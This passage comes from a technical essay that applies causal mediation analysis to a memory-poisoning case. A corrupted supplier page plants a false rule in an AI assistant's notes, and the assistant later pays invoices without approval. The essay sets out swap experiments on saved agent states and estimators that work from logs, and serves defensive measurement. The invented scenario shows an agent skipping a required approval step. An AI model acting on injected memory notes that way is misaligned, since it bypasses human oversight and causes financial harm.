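= Σₘ E[Y | X = x, M = m] · P(M = m | X = x′)

The first step uses only the rules of probability and the third part of consistency. The next line drops the condition M(x′) = m, as the bottom row of the table allows. The line after that uses the other three rows to restrict the calculation to sessions in which the page and notes actually had those values. Consistency then allows the potential outcomes to be replaced with logged ones. If C is included, the analyst does the calculation for each value of C and averages the results.

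The last line is the mediation formula. It takes payment rates from sessions with one version of the page and weights them by how often each memory follows the other version. In the variation where 10% of clean sessions have a false note anyway, the average for a corrupted page with clean-page notes is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.36. Subtracting the average for clean sessions gives the pure direct effect:

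Σₘ {E[Y | X = 1, M = m] − E[Y | X = 0, M = m]} · P(M = m | X = 0)

Pearl reads this as a weighted average of controlled direct effects, with weights that come from the memories a clean page leaves. The total indirect effect is

Σₘ E[Y | X = 1, M = m] · {P(M = m | X = 1) − P(M = m | X = 0)}.

If the relationships are linear and there is no interaction, the indirect effect reduces to Baron and Kenny's product ab. Imai and colleagues prove that this product has a causal meaning under sequential ignorability if the equations are correct.

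### Why randomising the page does not randomise the notes

Using a coin flip to choose which page the assistant sees guarantees only the assumptions in the top two rows of the table. The hurried employee, for example, would still influence both the notes and the payment.

Imai and colleagues illustrate this with a 1997 experiment in which Nelson, Clawson and Oxley randomly showed 136 students one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report framed the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report raised the average importance that students gave to public order by 0.67 points and lowered their tolerance of the Klan by 0.54. The researchers wanted to know whether the change in the importance of public order caused the change in tolerance, but they had randomised only the report. Conservative students may care more about public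 order and also, in some cases, sympathise more with groups like the Klan, whichever report they watched.

A hidden cause that affects both the saved note and the payment can make the mediation formula give an indirect effect where none exists. Suppose half of the employees are hurried. After a corrupted page, the memory writer saves the false rule in 90% of hurried sessions and 30% of the others, and it never saves the rule after a clean page. The assistant ignores its notes, and with a corrupted page it pays without approval in 60% of hurried sessions and 20% of the others. The payment rate is then 50% in corrupted sessions with the false note and 25% in those without it, because hurried employees make up most of the first group and few of the second. The overall rate in corrupted sessions is 40%, so the formula gives a total indirect effect of 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. An analyst who had recorded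 which employees were hurried and analyzed the two kinds of session separately would have found the true effect, which is zero.

Task difficulty is another such cause. If the invoice history is tangled, the memory writer may condense more and drop the detail that the rule was only the supplier's claim. The same tangled history may make the assistant lose track of the approval step on Thursday. Model version is also a cause when a log covers several versions, because a weaker version may uncritically copy claims into its notes and uncritically follow them. The log usually records the version number, so the analyst can compare sessions within one version. Difficulty is harder to record, and the obvious measure, session length, is a bad one if the false rule itself makes sessions shorter.

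Other material in the same session needs the most care. An outdated internal guide that exempts small invoices could prompt both a false note on Monday and a payment on Thursday. If the assistant opened the guide before it saw the supplier's page, the guide belongs in C. But if the assistant looked for the guide because of the supplier's claim, reading it was a consequence of the page, and adding the guide to C no longer solves the problem.

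### When the input changes a shared cause

Suppose the payment software has a "trusted supplier" setting, which the assistant can switch on but never reads again. The false rule on Monday's page makes the assistant more likely to switch it on. If it does, the memory writer, which summarises what the assistant did, is more likely to record the rule, and the software does not require approval on Thursday. The setting, L, is therefore a shared cause of the notes and the payment, and the page affects it. In one long session, the agent's plan could also be such a cause, since the plan shapes both what the agent saves and what it does next. So could a working file that the analyst has not counted as memory.

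Ignoring L leaves the notes and the payment with a shared cause that the analysis doesn't adjust for. Treating L as part of C is also wrong, because L carries some of the page's own effect. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes the same problem in a medical study and concludes that the natural effects are generally not identified there, meaning that the assumptions and unlimited data would not narrow each effect down to a single number.

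Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show where the trouble comes from with a set of equations:

L(x) = f_L(x, ε_L)

M(x) = f_M(x, L(x), ε_M)

Y(x, m) = f_Y(x, m, L(x), ε_Y)

The ε terms are independent of one another and stand for everything else that varies between sessions. The outcome Y(1, M(0)) depends on L(1), the setting after a corrupted page. It also depends, through the notes, on L(0), the setting after a clean page. L(0) and L(1) are related because both depend on the same ε_L, but we can observe only one of them in any session.

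In an invented example, the assistant switches the setting on in 20% of clean sessions and 60% of corrupted ones. After a clean page, the notes contain the false rule exactly when the setting is on. After a corrupted page, the assistant pays without approval only if the setting is on and the notes contain the rule. Y(1, M(0)) is then 1 only in sessions where the setting would be on both after a clean page and after a corrupted one. That could be 20% of sessions, if the assistant would also switch the setting on after a corrupted page in every session where it does so after a clean one, or 0%, if it would do so in none of them. The logs would look the same in both cases, even if they recorded the setting perfectly.

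Imai and colleagues credit Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) with the general result. Miles adds that even a well-controlled randomised experiment cannot rule out such a variable. Extra assumptions can rescue the natural effects. One is that a corrupted page never makes the assistant less likely to switch the setting on, which would settle the answer at 20% in this example. Another, from Robins, is that the page's direct effect in each session is the same whatever the notes contain:

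Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) = B, where B does not depend on m.

That rules out any interaction between the page and the notes, so it is false in the original supplier example.

### The dispute over cross-world assumptions

Even without a variable like L, the derivation needed Y(1, m) to be independent of M(0). This is a cross-world assumption because it relates the payment under a corrupted page to the notes under a clean one, and the same session cannot have both. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls it the stronger condition "because no physical experiment can ensure it".

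The disagreement comes from two readings of the same causal graph. Robins assumes independence only among quantities that could occur together under one setting of the page. Pearl assumes that each variable has its own independent source of random variation, which stays the same whichever page appears. This assumption implies cross-world independence.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) argue in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* that the readings differ in whether an experiment could prove them wrong. To check for an ordinary shared cause of notes and payment, a company could randomise both the page and the notes, giving four groups, and compare the payment rates with those from an experiment that randomised only the page. A difference would reveal the shared cause. No experiment on the page, the notes and the payment could reveal a violation of the cross-world assumption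 in this way.

They give an invented medical example in which it fails. Some people join a trial of ivermectin, a treatment for river blindness. The trial assigns the drug at random and offers a clinic that treats a side effect harmful to eyesight. Everyone else decides for themselves whether to take the drug, and has no clinic. Willingness to accept medical care influences who takes ivermectin outside the trial and, through the clinic, eyesight inside the trial. It does not influence both in either group. The four-group experiment would therefore reveal no problem, but the mediation formula would give the wrong direct effect of being in the trial.

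An agent could have the same problem. Suppose that employees review the notes after a clean page, and that after a corrupted page a security filter writes the notes itself and shows the employee a warning on Thursday. An employee's caution would then affect the notes only after a clean page and the payment only after a corrupted one.

Defenders reply that people are usually asking about natural effects. Pearl quotes a court ruling on employment discrimination, in which the question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race and everything else been the same. "Everything else" includes the qualifications this employee actually has, and a natural direct effect treats the mediator the same way. A controlled direct effect would instead give every applicant the same qualifications, which is not the comparison the court described.

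Miles gives a more precise argument, although his paper is not a defence of the assumption. He takes "the effect goes through M" to mean that changing the exposure changes M for some individual, and that this change in M changes that individual's outcome. If this happens to nobody, a measure of the indirect effect should be zero. The natural indirect effect always meets this requirement because it is the average of those individual changes.

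Both sides have a point, but the defenders are arguing about what the words mean and the critics about what an experiment can establish. Andrews and Didelez accept the critics' objections but still think the study of causal pathways useful. They recommend that analysts look for causes that act across the two conditions and report the range of answers consistent with the data when the assumption is dropped. In the variation with false notes in 10% of clean sessions, that range for the pure direct effect is 0.14 to 0.34, while the mediation formula gives 0.30. In the original example only one value is possible, because a clean page always leaves the memory in the same state with respect to the false rule, and a constant is independent of every other variable.

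The objection is also weaker for agents than for patients. Robins and colleagues make an exception for rare cases where the same subject can go through both conditions with no carryover between them. A company can restore an agent to an earlier state, which makes experiments on the missing pairings possible. If it also holds constant the model, the requests and everything the agent can read, the only thing that still varies is the random choice of words, which the agent makes anew in each session. Logs from ordinary use don't have these advantages, because the company neither restores the agent nor holds these conditions constant.

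### Drawing the memory at random

Interventional effects avoid the cross-world assumption by changing the question. Each session receives notes that the analyst draws at random from a pool, in place of the notes it would itself have had. Let G(x) be a draw from the notes that page x produces in sessions with the same C. The effects are:

Interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

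Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

With a measured variable like the trusted-supplier setting, and again leaving out C, the indirect effect equals

Σₘ Σₗ E[Y | X = 1, L = l, M = m] · P(L = l | X = 1) · {P(M = m | X = 1) − P(M = m | X = 0)}.

The formula works because a random draw is independent of the session's own setting, so we don't need to know how L(0) and L(1) are related. In the invented numbers above, the setting is on in 60% of corrupted sessions and a note from the clean pool is false 20% of the time. E[Y(1, G(0))] is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, whereas the natural version could be anything from 0 to 0.20. Without a variable like L, the formula is the same as the mediation formula, so an analyst who doubts only the cross-world assumption can keep the same estimate and give it the interventional interpretation.

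One drawback is that the two effects need not add up to the total effect. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) explains that they add up to a different effect, E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(0, G(0))], in which every session has random notes.

Miles raised the more serious objection that an interventional indirect effect can be non-zero when nobody is affected through the mediator. Suppose half of a company's customers have switched off memory retrieval. Their assistants save the false rule in 90% of corrupted sessions and 10% of clean ones, but never read it. For the other half, staff write the notes, which contain the false rule 10% of the time whichever page appears. With a corrupted page, these assistants skip approval exactly when their notes contain the rule. The page never changes a payment by changing the notes. But the pool of notes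 is 50% false after corrupted pages and 10% false after clean ones. When notes are drawn at random from the pool, assistants that obey their notes can receive ones saved by assistants that never read them. Drawing from the corrupted pool instead of the clean one therefore raises the obeying assistants' rate of unapproved payment by 0.40 and the overall rate by 0.20.

An analyst who recorded the retrieval setting could draw notes within each half and would correctly get zero. Drawing the mediator separately for each group does not help in Miles's counterexample, because the exposure changes the variable that separates the groups. The conditions for the formula all hold there, but the effect can still come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4.

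VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen wrote in 2017 that this could happen only in extremely unusual settings, where the exposure changes the mediator for one set of people and the mediator changes the outcome for a completely different set. Miles replies that ruling out such settings is itself an assumption. Even when the two sets overlap, the estimate can have the wrong sign although every individual effect through the mediator goes in the same direction. For agents, the separation seems less unusual, because different customers use different memory settings.

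The interventional indirect effect still has a causal meaning. With the corrupted page online, it is the rate of unapproved payment when every assistant gets notes from a random corrupted session, minus the rate when every assistant gets notes from a random clean session. It can differ from the benefit of replacing the notes the assistants already have. In the retrieval example, the interventional indirect effect is 0.20, but replacing the assistants' existing notes with notes from random clean sessions would not change the rate.

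### Splitting the input

In 2010, Robins and Richardson proposed an alternative that divides the cause into components and does not intervene on the mediator. Robins and colleagues develop it with an example about smoking, high blood pressure and heart attacks. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and everything else in a cigarette affects them only in other ways. Smokers get both and non-smokers get neither, but a nicotine-free cigarette would deliver everything except the nicotine. The heart attack rate among people who smoked it would be a fact about a real product, and defining that rate would not require referring to two worlds at once.

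For agents, let X_M be the part of the input that acts through memory and X_Y the part that acts directly. In existing data, both always equal X. The separable effects are:

Separable direct effect = E[Y(X_Y = 1, X_M = 0)] − E[Y(X_Y = 0, X_M = 0)]

Separable indirect effect = E[Y(X_Y = 1, X_M = 1)] − E[Y(X_Y = 1, X_M = 0)]

If X_M affects the payment only through the notes, X_Y does not affect the notes, and the notes and the payment have no unmeasured shared cause, the missing average comes from the mediation formula once more:

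E[Y(X_Y = 1, X_M = 0)] = Σₘ E[Y | X = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | X = 0).

The difference is that someone can test the answer by delivering the parts separately. *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) points out another advantage, which is that the definition doesn't require intervening on the intermediate variable, so nobody has to write a note on the assistant's behalf.

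The supplier example has a natural split because the assistant reads the page twice. Only Monday's version can affect the notes, since they are already written by Thursday. Showing the assistant a clean page on Monday and a corrupted one on Thursday would produce the average of 0.30 directly, and the reverse order would produce 0.34. An agent that reads a page once, then both acts on it and saves it, has no such obvious split.

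A variable like the trusted-supplier setting does less damage here, as long as only one part of the input affects it. If that part is X_M, the missing average is

Σₘ Σₗ E[Y | X = 1, L = l, M = m] · P(M = m | X = 0, L = l) · P(L = l | X = 0).

If only X_Y affects L, the last factor becomes P(L = l | X = 1). If both X_M and X_Y affect L, the average is not identified. The setting belongs with X_M because the assistant changes it on Monday. With that choice, the invented numbers give 0.20.

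However, that number means something different from the others. Monday's page now reaches the payment through both the setting and the notes, and the separable indirect effect counts both routes. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) argues that separable effects can no longer be interpreted as mediation in such cases. The company would learn how much harm came from Monday's reading of the page, but not how much of that harm it could undo by deleting the note.

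## Swapping memories between paired runs

The company can run the missing combination, a corrupted page with notes from a clean one, to find out how much harm it could undo by deleting the note. One copy of the assistant reads a clean page on Monday and writes its notes. Another copy receives those notes and reads the corrupted page on Thursday. The share of such runs that end in an unapproved payment estimates E[Y(1, M(0))], which an analyst working from logs has to infer.

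### What a saved state makes possible

Only one potential outcome can be observed for each person or run, but *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) notes that this problem goes away for units that are identical, or that return exactly to their initial state after treatment. Patients rarely return to that state. Robins and colleagues explain that to observe the mixed condition in a patient, a researcher would have to give one treatment, record the mediator, and then run a second experiment on the same person with the other treatment and the recorded mediator value. By then the first treatment may have changed the person. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) calls such carryover effects the main source of confounding when researchers test the same people twice. Researchers usually randomise the order to address this, but the paper says it is often too optimistic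 to assume that randomising cancels the effects out.

*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) turns this limit into a formal assumption that a unit can go through a given causal mechanism at most once. A patient who takes an antidote and starts again counts as a new unit, because they may have developed a tolerance to the drug. In their conference slides, Raghavan and Bareinboim say they are not considering "environments like simulators or open-source LLMs". An analyst who controls an agent's model, files and tools can put the same agent through the same mechanism as often as the budget allows.

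Developers already restore agents to earlier states for other purposes. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes agents that learn from actions they did not take, after checking those actions from a copy or reset of the original state. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses restored states to catch malicious instructions hidden in documents and tool results. Before the agent acts, the software saves a snapshot and reruns the decision under up to four conditions, which combine either the user's real request or a fixed substitute with either the original outside material or a version without the suspect passages. Every rerun gets the same stored tool results, and the software carries out none of the actions the model proposes. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, the attacks succeeded against an undefended agent in 26% to 39% of cases on average, depending on the model,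 and never against the defended one. The reruns vary the user's request and the outside material, so they do not separate the effect of a page from that of a note. They do show that saving and replaying an agent's state is practical even when the model is a remote black box.

The closest precedent in statistics is the crossover design in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013). Each subject receives one treatment at random, and the researchers record the mediator and the outcome. The subject then receives the other treatment, while the researchers set the mediator to its recorded value. For the supplier page, the total indirect effect would be the payment rate in first runs with the corrupted page minus the rate in second runs of assistants that started with the clean page, or 0.78 − 0.30 = 0.48. The design assumes that setting the mediator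 has no effect of its own and that nothing carries over from the first period, which restoring the agent ensures. Imai and colleagues point out that without these assumptions, the second period adds no relevant information.

### The procedure

The memory swap uses all four combinations of page and notes. For each task, such as handling one supplier's invoice:

1. Save the state before Monday's session: the model version and settings, the instructions, the notes, the files, the payment system and everything the browser can fetch.
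2. Make two copies. Run Monday's session with the clean page in one and with the corrupted page in the other, and keep the notes, M(0) and M(1).
3. Make four new copies of the saved state. Put M(0) into two of them and M(1) into the other two.
4. Run Thursday's session in all four, with new random choices. For each set of notes, show one copy the clean page and the other the corrupted page, and record whether the assistant pays without approval.
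5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then move on to the next task.
6. Average the outcomes in each arm and compute the effects.

Write p(x, x′) for the payment rate with page x on Thursday and notes from page x′. These four rates estimate the four averages, so the pure and total effects are the same differences as before. The total indirect effect, for example, is p(1, 1) − p(1, 0). The mediated interaction is

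p(1, 1) − p(1, 0) − p(0, 1) + p(0, 0),

which is 0.16 with the supplier probabilities.

A simpler experiment would measure how often corrupted pages produce false notes, then plant a false note in randomly chosen runs to measure its effect, and multiply the two results. Imai and colleagues warn against multiplying averages this way. If the effects differ between units, the average indirect effect can be negative even when both effects are positive on average. An assistant might, for example, save the false rule mostly in tasks where it later ignores its notes. The swap avoids this error because each saved state gets the notes it would have produced itself.

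An empty memory is also a poor substitute for M(0). An assistant with empty notes has lost the delivery times along with the false rule, and may behave differently just because the delivery times are missing. Comparisons with an empty memory still help to decide whether an agent should use a memory at all. *ConMem* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without a memory, and Srivastava's *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third run with a perturbed version of the memory.

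### The precedent inside language models

Researchers used swaps inside language models before they used them on agent memory. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the text and set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the text and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". Most of the effect passed through a small part of the network. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect of changing the word, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in a nonlinear model.

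The method has since become a standard tool, known as activation patching. Researchers use it and related interventions to find the layers, word positions and components that produce a given output. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Become Memories* that this work is limited to a single generated text. They study whole dialogues, pairing correct and erroneous memories with correct and erroneous replies in every combination.

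Swapping a notes file is simpler than swapping neurons because, as Srivastava points out, people can read and edit stored memory directly. Measuring the result takes more work, because an unapproved payment comes at the end of a session full of random choices, and the analyst has to repeat the session to estimate its probability. Vig and colleagues could read the probability of the next word directly from the model.

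### Which assumptions remain

| Assumption | Status under the memory swap |
|---|---|
| No shared cause of page and notes, or of page and payment | Holds, because the analyst sets the page and starts from the same saved state |
| No shared cause of notes and payment | Holds within each saved state if Thursday's random choices are independent of Monday's |
| Cross-world independence | Holds under the same condition |
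| Positivity | Holds, because the analyst runs all four combinations |
| No interference between runs | Holds if the copies share nothing that they can change |
| Consistency | Does not follow from the design, because notes that the analyst installs may not work like notes the assistant wrote |

The practical conditions resemble those in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which compares runs that start from the same state and differ only in one memory write. Each copy must have the memory the analyst assigned to it. Copies must not alter one another, and the original text must have no way to reach the later session except through memory. In the supplier example, the page may reach Thursday's session, but only in the version the analyst chose.

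Leaks are the most likely failure. A browser cache might still hold Monday's corrupted page and show it to an assistant that should see the clean one. A search index built from the old notes might return the false rule after the notes file has changed. To check for leaks, the company can add runs that go from Monday to Thursday with no swap. If nothing leaks, the assistant should pay without approval as often in these runs as in swapped runs with the same page on both days. Imai and colleagues suggest a similar optional group as a check for carryover.

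The provider of a hosted model may change it between one arm and the next, and a saved state can't prevent that. The company should use a fixed model version where the provider allows it, and run the four arms close together in random order so that any change affects them all about equally.

The installed notes also have to be plausible in their new setting. Notes from a clean page can plausibly accompany a corrupted one, since suppliers do edit their pages. But a file dated after the session that supposedly wrote it, or a task log that mentions a note no longer in the file, could make the assistant suspicious and more careful than usual. Interventions on model internals have a similar weakness. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2025) found that commonly used techniques have considerable undesired side effects.

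### What should move with the notes

The company can also create the mixed condition without editing any file. It can split the input, as in the separable effects approach, and use a clean page on Monday and a corrupted one on Thursday. Raghavan and Bareinboim use the same idea for a camera system that issues speeding tickets. To learn whether a car's colour affects the system's decision directly, and not just through the car's speed, auditors recolour the car in the footage, after its real colour has had its influence on the driving.

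If the notes are all that Monday's session leaves behind, both methods give 0.30. If Monday also changes something else, they can disagree badly. In the earlier trusted-supplier example, an unapproved payment requires both the setting and a false note. The setting is on after 60% of corrupted Mondays and 20% of clean ones, and those same 20% leave a false note. Clean-page notes then produce three different payment rates:

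| What the assistant has on Thursday | Payment rate |
|---|---|
| Everything left by a clean Monday | 0.20 |
| Notes from a clean Monday, setting from a corrupted Monday | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| Notes from a clean Monday, setting still off as in the saved state | 0 |

The first rate would apply if the page had been clean on Monday. The second applies if the company replaces the notes afterwards but overlooks the setting. The procedure above gives the third rate, because it installs the notes in a copy from before Monday. An analyst who wants to count the setting as part of the direct route should install the notes in a copy saved after Monday's session.

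Showing the pages in all four Monday and Thursday combinations reveals such leftovers. Among runs with the same notes and the same page on Thursday, Monday's page should make no difference to payment. Robins and colleagues derive this kind of prediction for their four-arm trial of cigarette components. A violation means either that Monday's page affects payment by another route or that the notes and the payment have a hidden common cause. Andrews and Didelez observe that such a cause makes it impossible to estimate separable effects from data in which both parts of the input were always the same. An experiment that delivers the parts separately avoids this problem.

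### Fresh draws and shared noise

In a swap, the clean-page notes come from one run and the payment from another. Strictly speaking, the assistant gets a random draw of the notes, as in the interventional effects, and not the very notes it would have written. To see when this matters, write s for the saved state and ε for the random choices in each session:

M(x) = f(x, s, ε_M)

Y(x, m) = g(x, m, s, ε_Y)

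If ε_M and ε_Y are independent, then within one saved state, the notes a run would have produced carry no information about how it would respond to notes. A fresh draw of notes from the same state therefore gives the same average outcome as the run's own notes, and averaging over states gives the natural effects. The draw must come from the same state because pooling notes across tasks would bring back shared causes such as the hurried employee.

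Noise that affects both sessions breaks the equality. Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, give the size of the gap for a randomised input and a mediator with two values. The natural effect minus the version with random draws is

Cov(M(1) − M(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)) for the total indirect effect, and

For the pure direct effect, the covariance is Cov(M(0), D(1) − D(0)), where D(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) is the page's effect in a run with the notes fixed at m.

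The first covariance is positive when the notes change the payment most in the runs where the page changes the notes.

Suppose the provider secretly serves two versions of the model and keeps each customer on one of them all week. After a corrupted page, version A always saves the false rule, and the note raises its payment rate from 0.10 to 1.00. Version B saves the rule in 60% of sessions, and the note raises its rate from 0.50 to 0.80. With half the customers on each version, the averages match the original example. The natural indirect effect is (1 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.30) / 2 = 0.54, but a swap that mixes the versions gives 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48. An analyst who knew about the versions could get 0.54 by swapping notes only between runs of the same version.

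An analyst who doesn't know can still detect the problem by giving some runs the notes from another run with the same page and the same saved state. In this example, assistants that see the corrupted page pay without approval in 84% of runs when they keep their own notes and in 78% when they get another run's notes. Yu and colleagues propose a related test that compares the total effect with its counterpart under randomly drawn mediators. In an illustrative analysis of a US housing-voucher trial, these effects on mental health were 0.084 and 0.002, respectively. Passing such a test doesn't prove equality, because notes from a clean page could still be related to how the run would respond to a corrupted one.

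Shared noise is hardest to avoid when an agent reads, saves and acts in one long session, because the input then affects the agent's plan, which in turn affects both what it saves and how it acts. In that case, as in the trusted-supplier setting, fresh draws give only the interventional effects.

### Seeds and the noise floor

A fixed seed makes a model's random choices repeatable, and the analyst can use the same seed in all four arms to make the arms more alike. Zou and colleagues allow any pairing of two runs' randomness, provided they specify it in advance and each run, taken alone, keeps its usual distribution. The choice of pairing affects the precision of the estimate but not the average difference.

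Using the same seed for both runs may not keep them similar for long, because once their texts differ by a word, the remaining random numbers apply to different choices. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* presents a more careful method, which works out what sampling noise could have produced a text and reuses that noise after the intervention. This requires the model's word probabilities, which many hosted services do not fully provide. Hosted models can also give different answers to the same request with the same seed, because the result may depend on the hardware and on what other requests the provider is processing. Even a perfectly repeatable run is a single draw, which isn't enough to estimate a probability. Zhang and colleagues include model randomness in their equations but use one replay per condition in their reported configuration, which may be enough to flag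 a suspicious action.

The difference between runs with identical inputs is the noise floor, and any claimed effect has to exceed it. *ConMem* makes a similar point, that answers can vary for reasons unrelated to memory. With the supplier probabilities, two runs with a clean page and clean notes differ in whether they make the payment in 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 4% of pairs. Two runs with a corrupted page and no false note differ in 42% of pairs. A single pair in which the payment disappears after a swap is therefore weak evidence that the note caused the payment.

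The company should measure the floor by swapping notes between clean runs, so that the comparison includes any effect of installing the file. It should do the same between corrupted runs, where the noise is much larger. Even with 50 runs in each group, the averages of two groups that both have a corrupted page and no false note will often differ by 0.10, and occasionally by almost 0.20.

More repeats make the four averages more precise, but they can't show how outcomes are related within one run. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) treats this dependence as one of the things an experiment must reproduce before it can sample a quantity that depends on it. A rerun with new random choices doesn't preserve the dependence, so the swap can't determine how many runs would need both the page and the note and how many would need only one.

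### How many runs

With n independent runs in each arm, the standard error of the interaction is

√{[p₁₁(1 − p₁₁) + p₁₀(1 − p₁₀) + p₀₁(1 − p₀₁) + p₀₀(1 − p₀₀)] / n},

where p₁₀ is short for p(1, 0), and so on. For the supplier page, the sum in square brackets is 0.172 + 0.210 + 0.224 + 0.020 = 0.626. The standard error is therefore about 0.11 with 50 runs per arm and 0.05 with 250. An estimate of 0.16 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.38 in the smaller experiment and 0.06 to 0.26 in the larger one. Fifty runs per arm are plenty for the total effect of 0.76, whose standard error is 0.06, but they can't establish that there is any interaction. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.16 at the usual 5% level, the company needs about 190 runs per arm, and an interaction half as large would need roughly four times as many. Using each set of notes in two arms,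 as the procedure does, lowers the standard error slightly, to 0.047 with 250 runs per arm.

These figures treat every run as independent, which repeats of the same task are not. If the interaction differs between tasks with a standard deviation of τ, and the company runs J tasks with K repeats per arm, the standard error is roughly

√[τ² / J + 0.626 / (JK)].

If τ = 0.3, ten repeats of each of 25 tasks give a standard error of 0.08, while one run of each of 250 tasks gives 0.05, although both designs use 250 runs per arm. With only 25 tasks, the standard error can't fall below 0.06, however many repeats the company runs. The company should therefore add suppliers and invoices before it adds repeats, and should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs.

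## Estimating the routes from logs

A company can't always rerun a session. The provider may have retired the model, the supplier's old page may be gone, or the notes may belong to a customer who won't allow experiments on them. The company then has to work from logs of past sessions and assume sequential ignorability, because a hidden cause such as the hurried employee can bias any estimate from logs.

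The examples below use the variation in which the false note appears after 10% of clean pages and 80% of corrupted ones, so all four combinations of page and note occur in the logs. The goal is to estimate the payment rate for a corrupted page with clean-page notes, which is 0.36.

### Regression

The most familiar method fits two models and combines them using the mediation formula. An outcome model predicts payment from the page, the notes and the recorded background C. A mediator model predicts the notes from the page and C. For each logged session, the analyst uses the mediator model to draw notes the agent might have written after reading a clean page, enters them into the outcome model with a corrupted page, and averages the predictions. Repeating the calculation on resampled logs gives a confidence interval.

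*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach, with 1,000 resamples, to estimate how much of a tutoring system's effect passed through students' engagement. For one measure of engagement, the indirect effect was 0.193 (interval 0.137 to 0.252) and the direct effect was −0.031 (−0.170 to 0.109). The indirect effect is therefore 119% of the total, though according to the study, sampling error alone can produce such a figure.

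A notes file is text, whereas engagement is a number, such as time spent. A full mediator model for the file would need a probability for every file the assistant might write, unless the analyst records only whether the file contains the false rule.

### Weighting

Weighting does without an outcome model. The analyst takes the sessions with a corrupted page and gives more weight to those whose notes resemble clean-page notes:

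w = P(M | X = 0, C) / P(M | X = 1, C)

A corrupted session with the false note gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125, and one without it gets 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5. The weighted payment rate is 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 4.5 × 0.30 = 0.36, which is the correct value. If corrupted pages are more common in some kinds of session than in others, the analyst also divides each weight by P(X = 1 | C).

These weights still contain the probability of the notes, but Bayes' theorem removes it. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) sets out the step, which in the notation of the supplier example is:

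W = P(M | X = 0, C) / [P(X = 1 | C) · P(M | X = 1, C)]

= P(X = 0 | M, C) / [P(X = 1 | M, C) · P(X = 0 | C)]

The last line contains only probabilities about the page, so the analyst can train a classifier to estimate the probability that the page was corrupted, given the notes file and C. *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) recommends this step for mediators made up of many variables, so it also suits text.

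If the classifier can always recognise the notes that follow a corrupted page, then no corrupted session has notes like those of a clean one, and positivity fails. The estimate becomes imprecise long before that point. A common measure of the information in weighted data is (Σw)² / Σw². By this measure, 1,000 corrupted sessions in the example contain as much information as about 246 equally weighted ones. If the memory writer saved the false rule after 98% of corrupted pages instead of 80%, that number would fall to about 25, because almost the whole estimate would come from the 20 sessions without the note.

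### Doubly robust estimators

A doubly robust estimator uses both kinds of model, so that one can make up for errors in the other. *Causal mediation analysis* shows how combining regression and weighting produces a range of estimators with different requirements. The version in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) needs models of the page, the notes and the payment. Write μ(M, C) for the predicted payment rate with a corrupted page and notes M, and η(C) for the average of μ over the notes that clean pages leave. The estimate is the average over all sessions of

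η(C) + [1{X = 0} / P(X = 0 | C)] · [μ(M, C) − η(C)] + 1{X = 1} · W · [Y − μ(M, C)],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the regression estimate. The second corrects it using the notes that clean pages actually left, and the third using the payments that followed corrupted pages. With enough data, the estimate is right if any two of the three models are right.

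Suppose the outcome model predicts a payment rate of 0.50 for a corrupted page without the false note, but the true rate is 0.30. Regression alone gives 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.54. In the third term, the sessions without the note have an average error of −0.20 and make up 90% of the total weight, so the correction is −0.18. This brings the estimate back to 0.36.

Double machine learning uses flexible models in this formula. The analyst trains them on one part of the log and applies them to another, and the formula's structure limits how much small model errors affect the result. *General targeted machine learning for modern causal mediation analysis* (2024) extends such estimators to mediators with many dimensions and to variables like the trusted-supplier setting. Estimating only a controlled direct effect requires less modeling. *Some Doubly and Multiply Robust Estimators of Controlled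 Direct Effects* (2020) describes an existing estimator that needs a correct model of the page and a correct model of either the payment or the notes.

The word "robust" refers only to errors in the models, so an unrecorded cause such as the employees' hurry would still bias the estimate.

### What the log has to contain

| Record | What it supplies |
|---|---|
| The full context of every model call, with the origin of each passage | Which version of the page the assistant saw, and whether a false rule came from the page or the notes |
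| The whole memory before and after each session | M, and which session wrote each note |
| Each retrieval, with the query, the ranking and the entries returned | Whether a stored note could have influenced the session |
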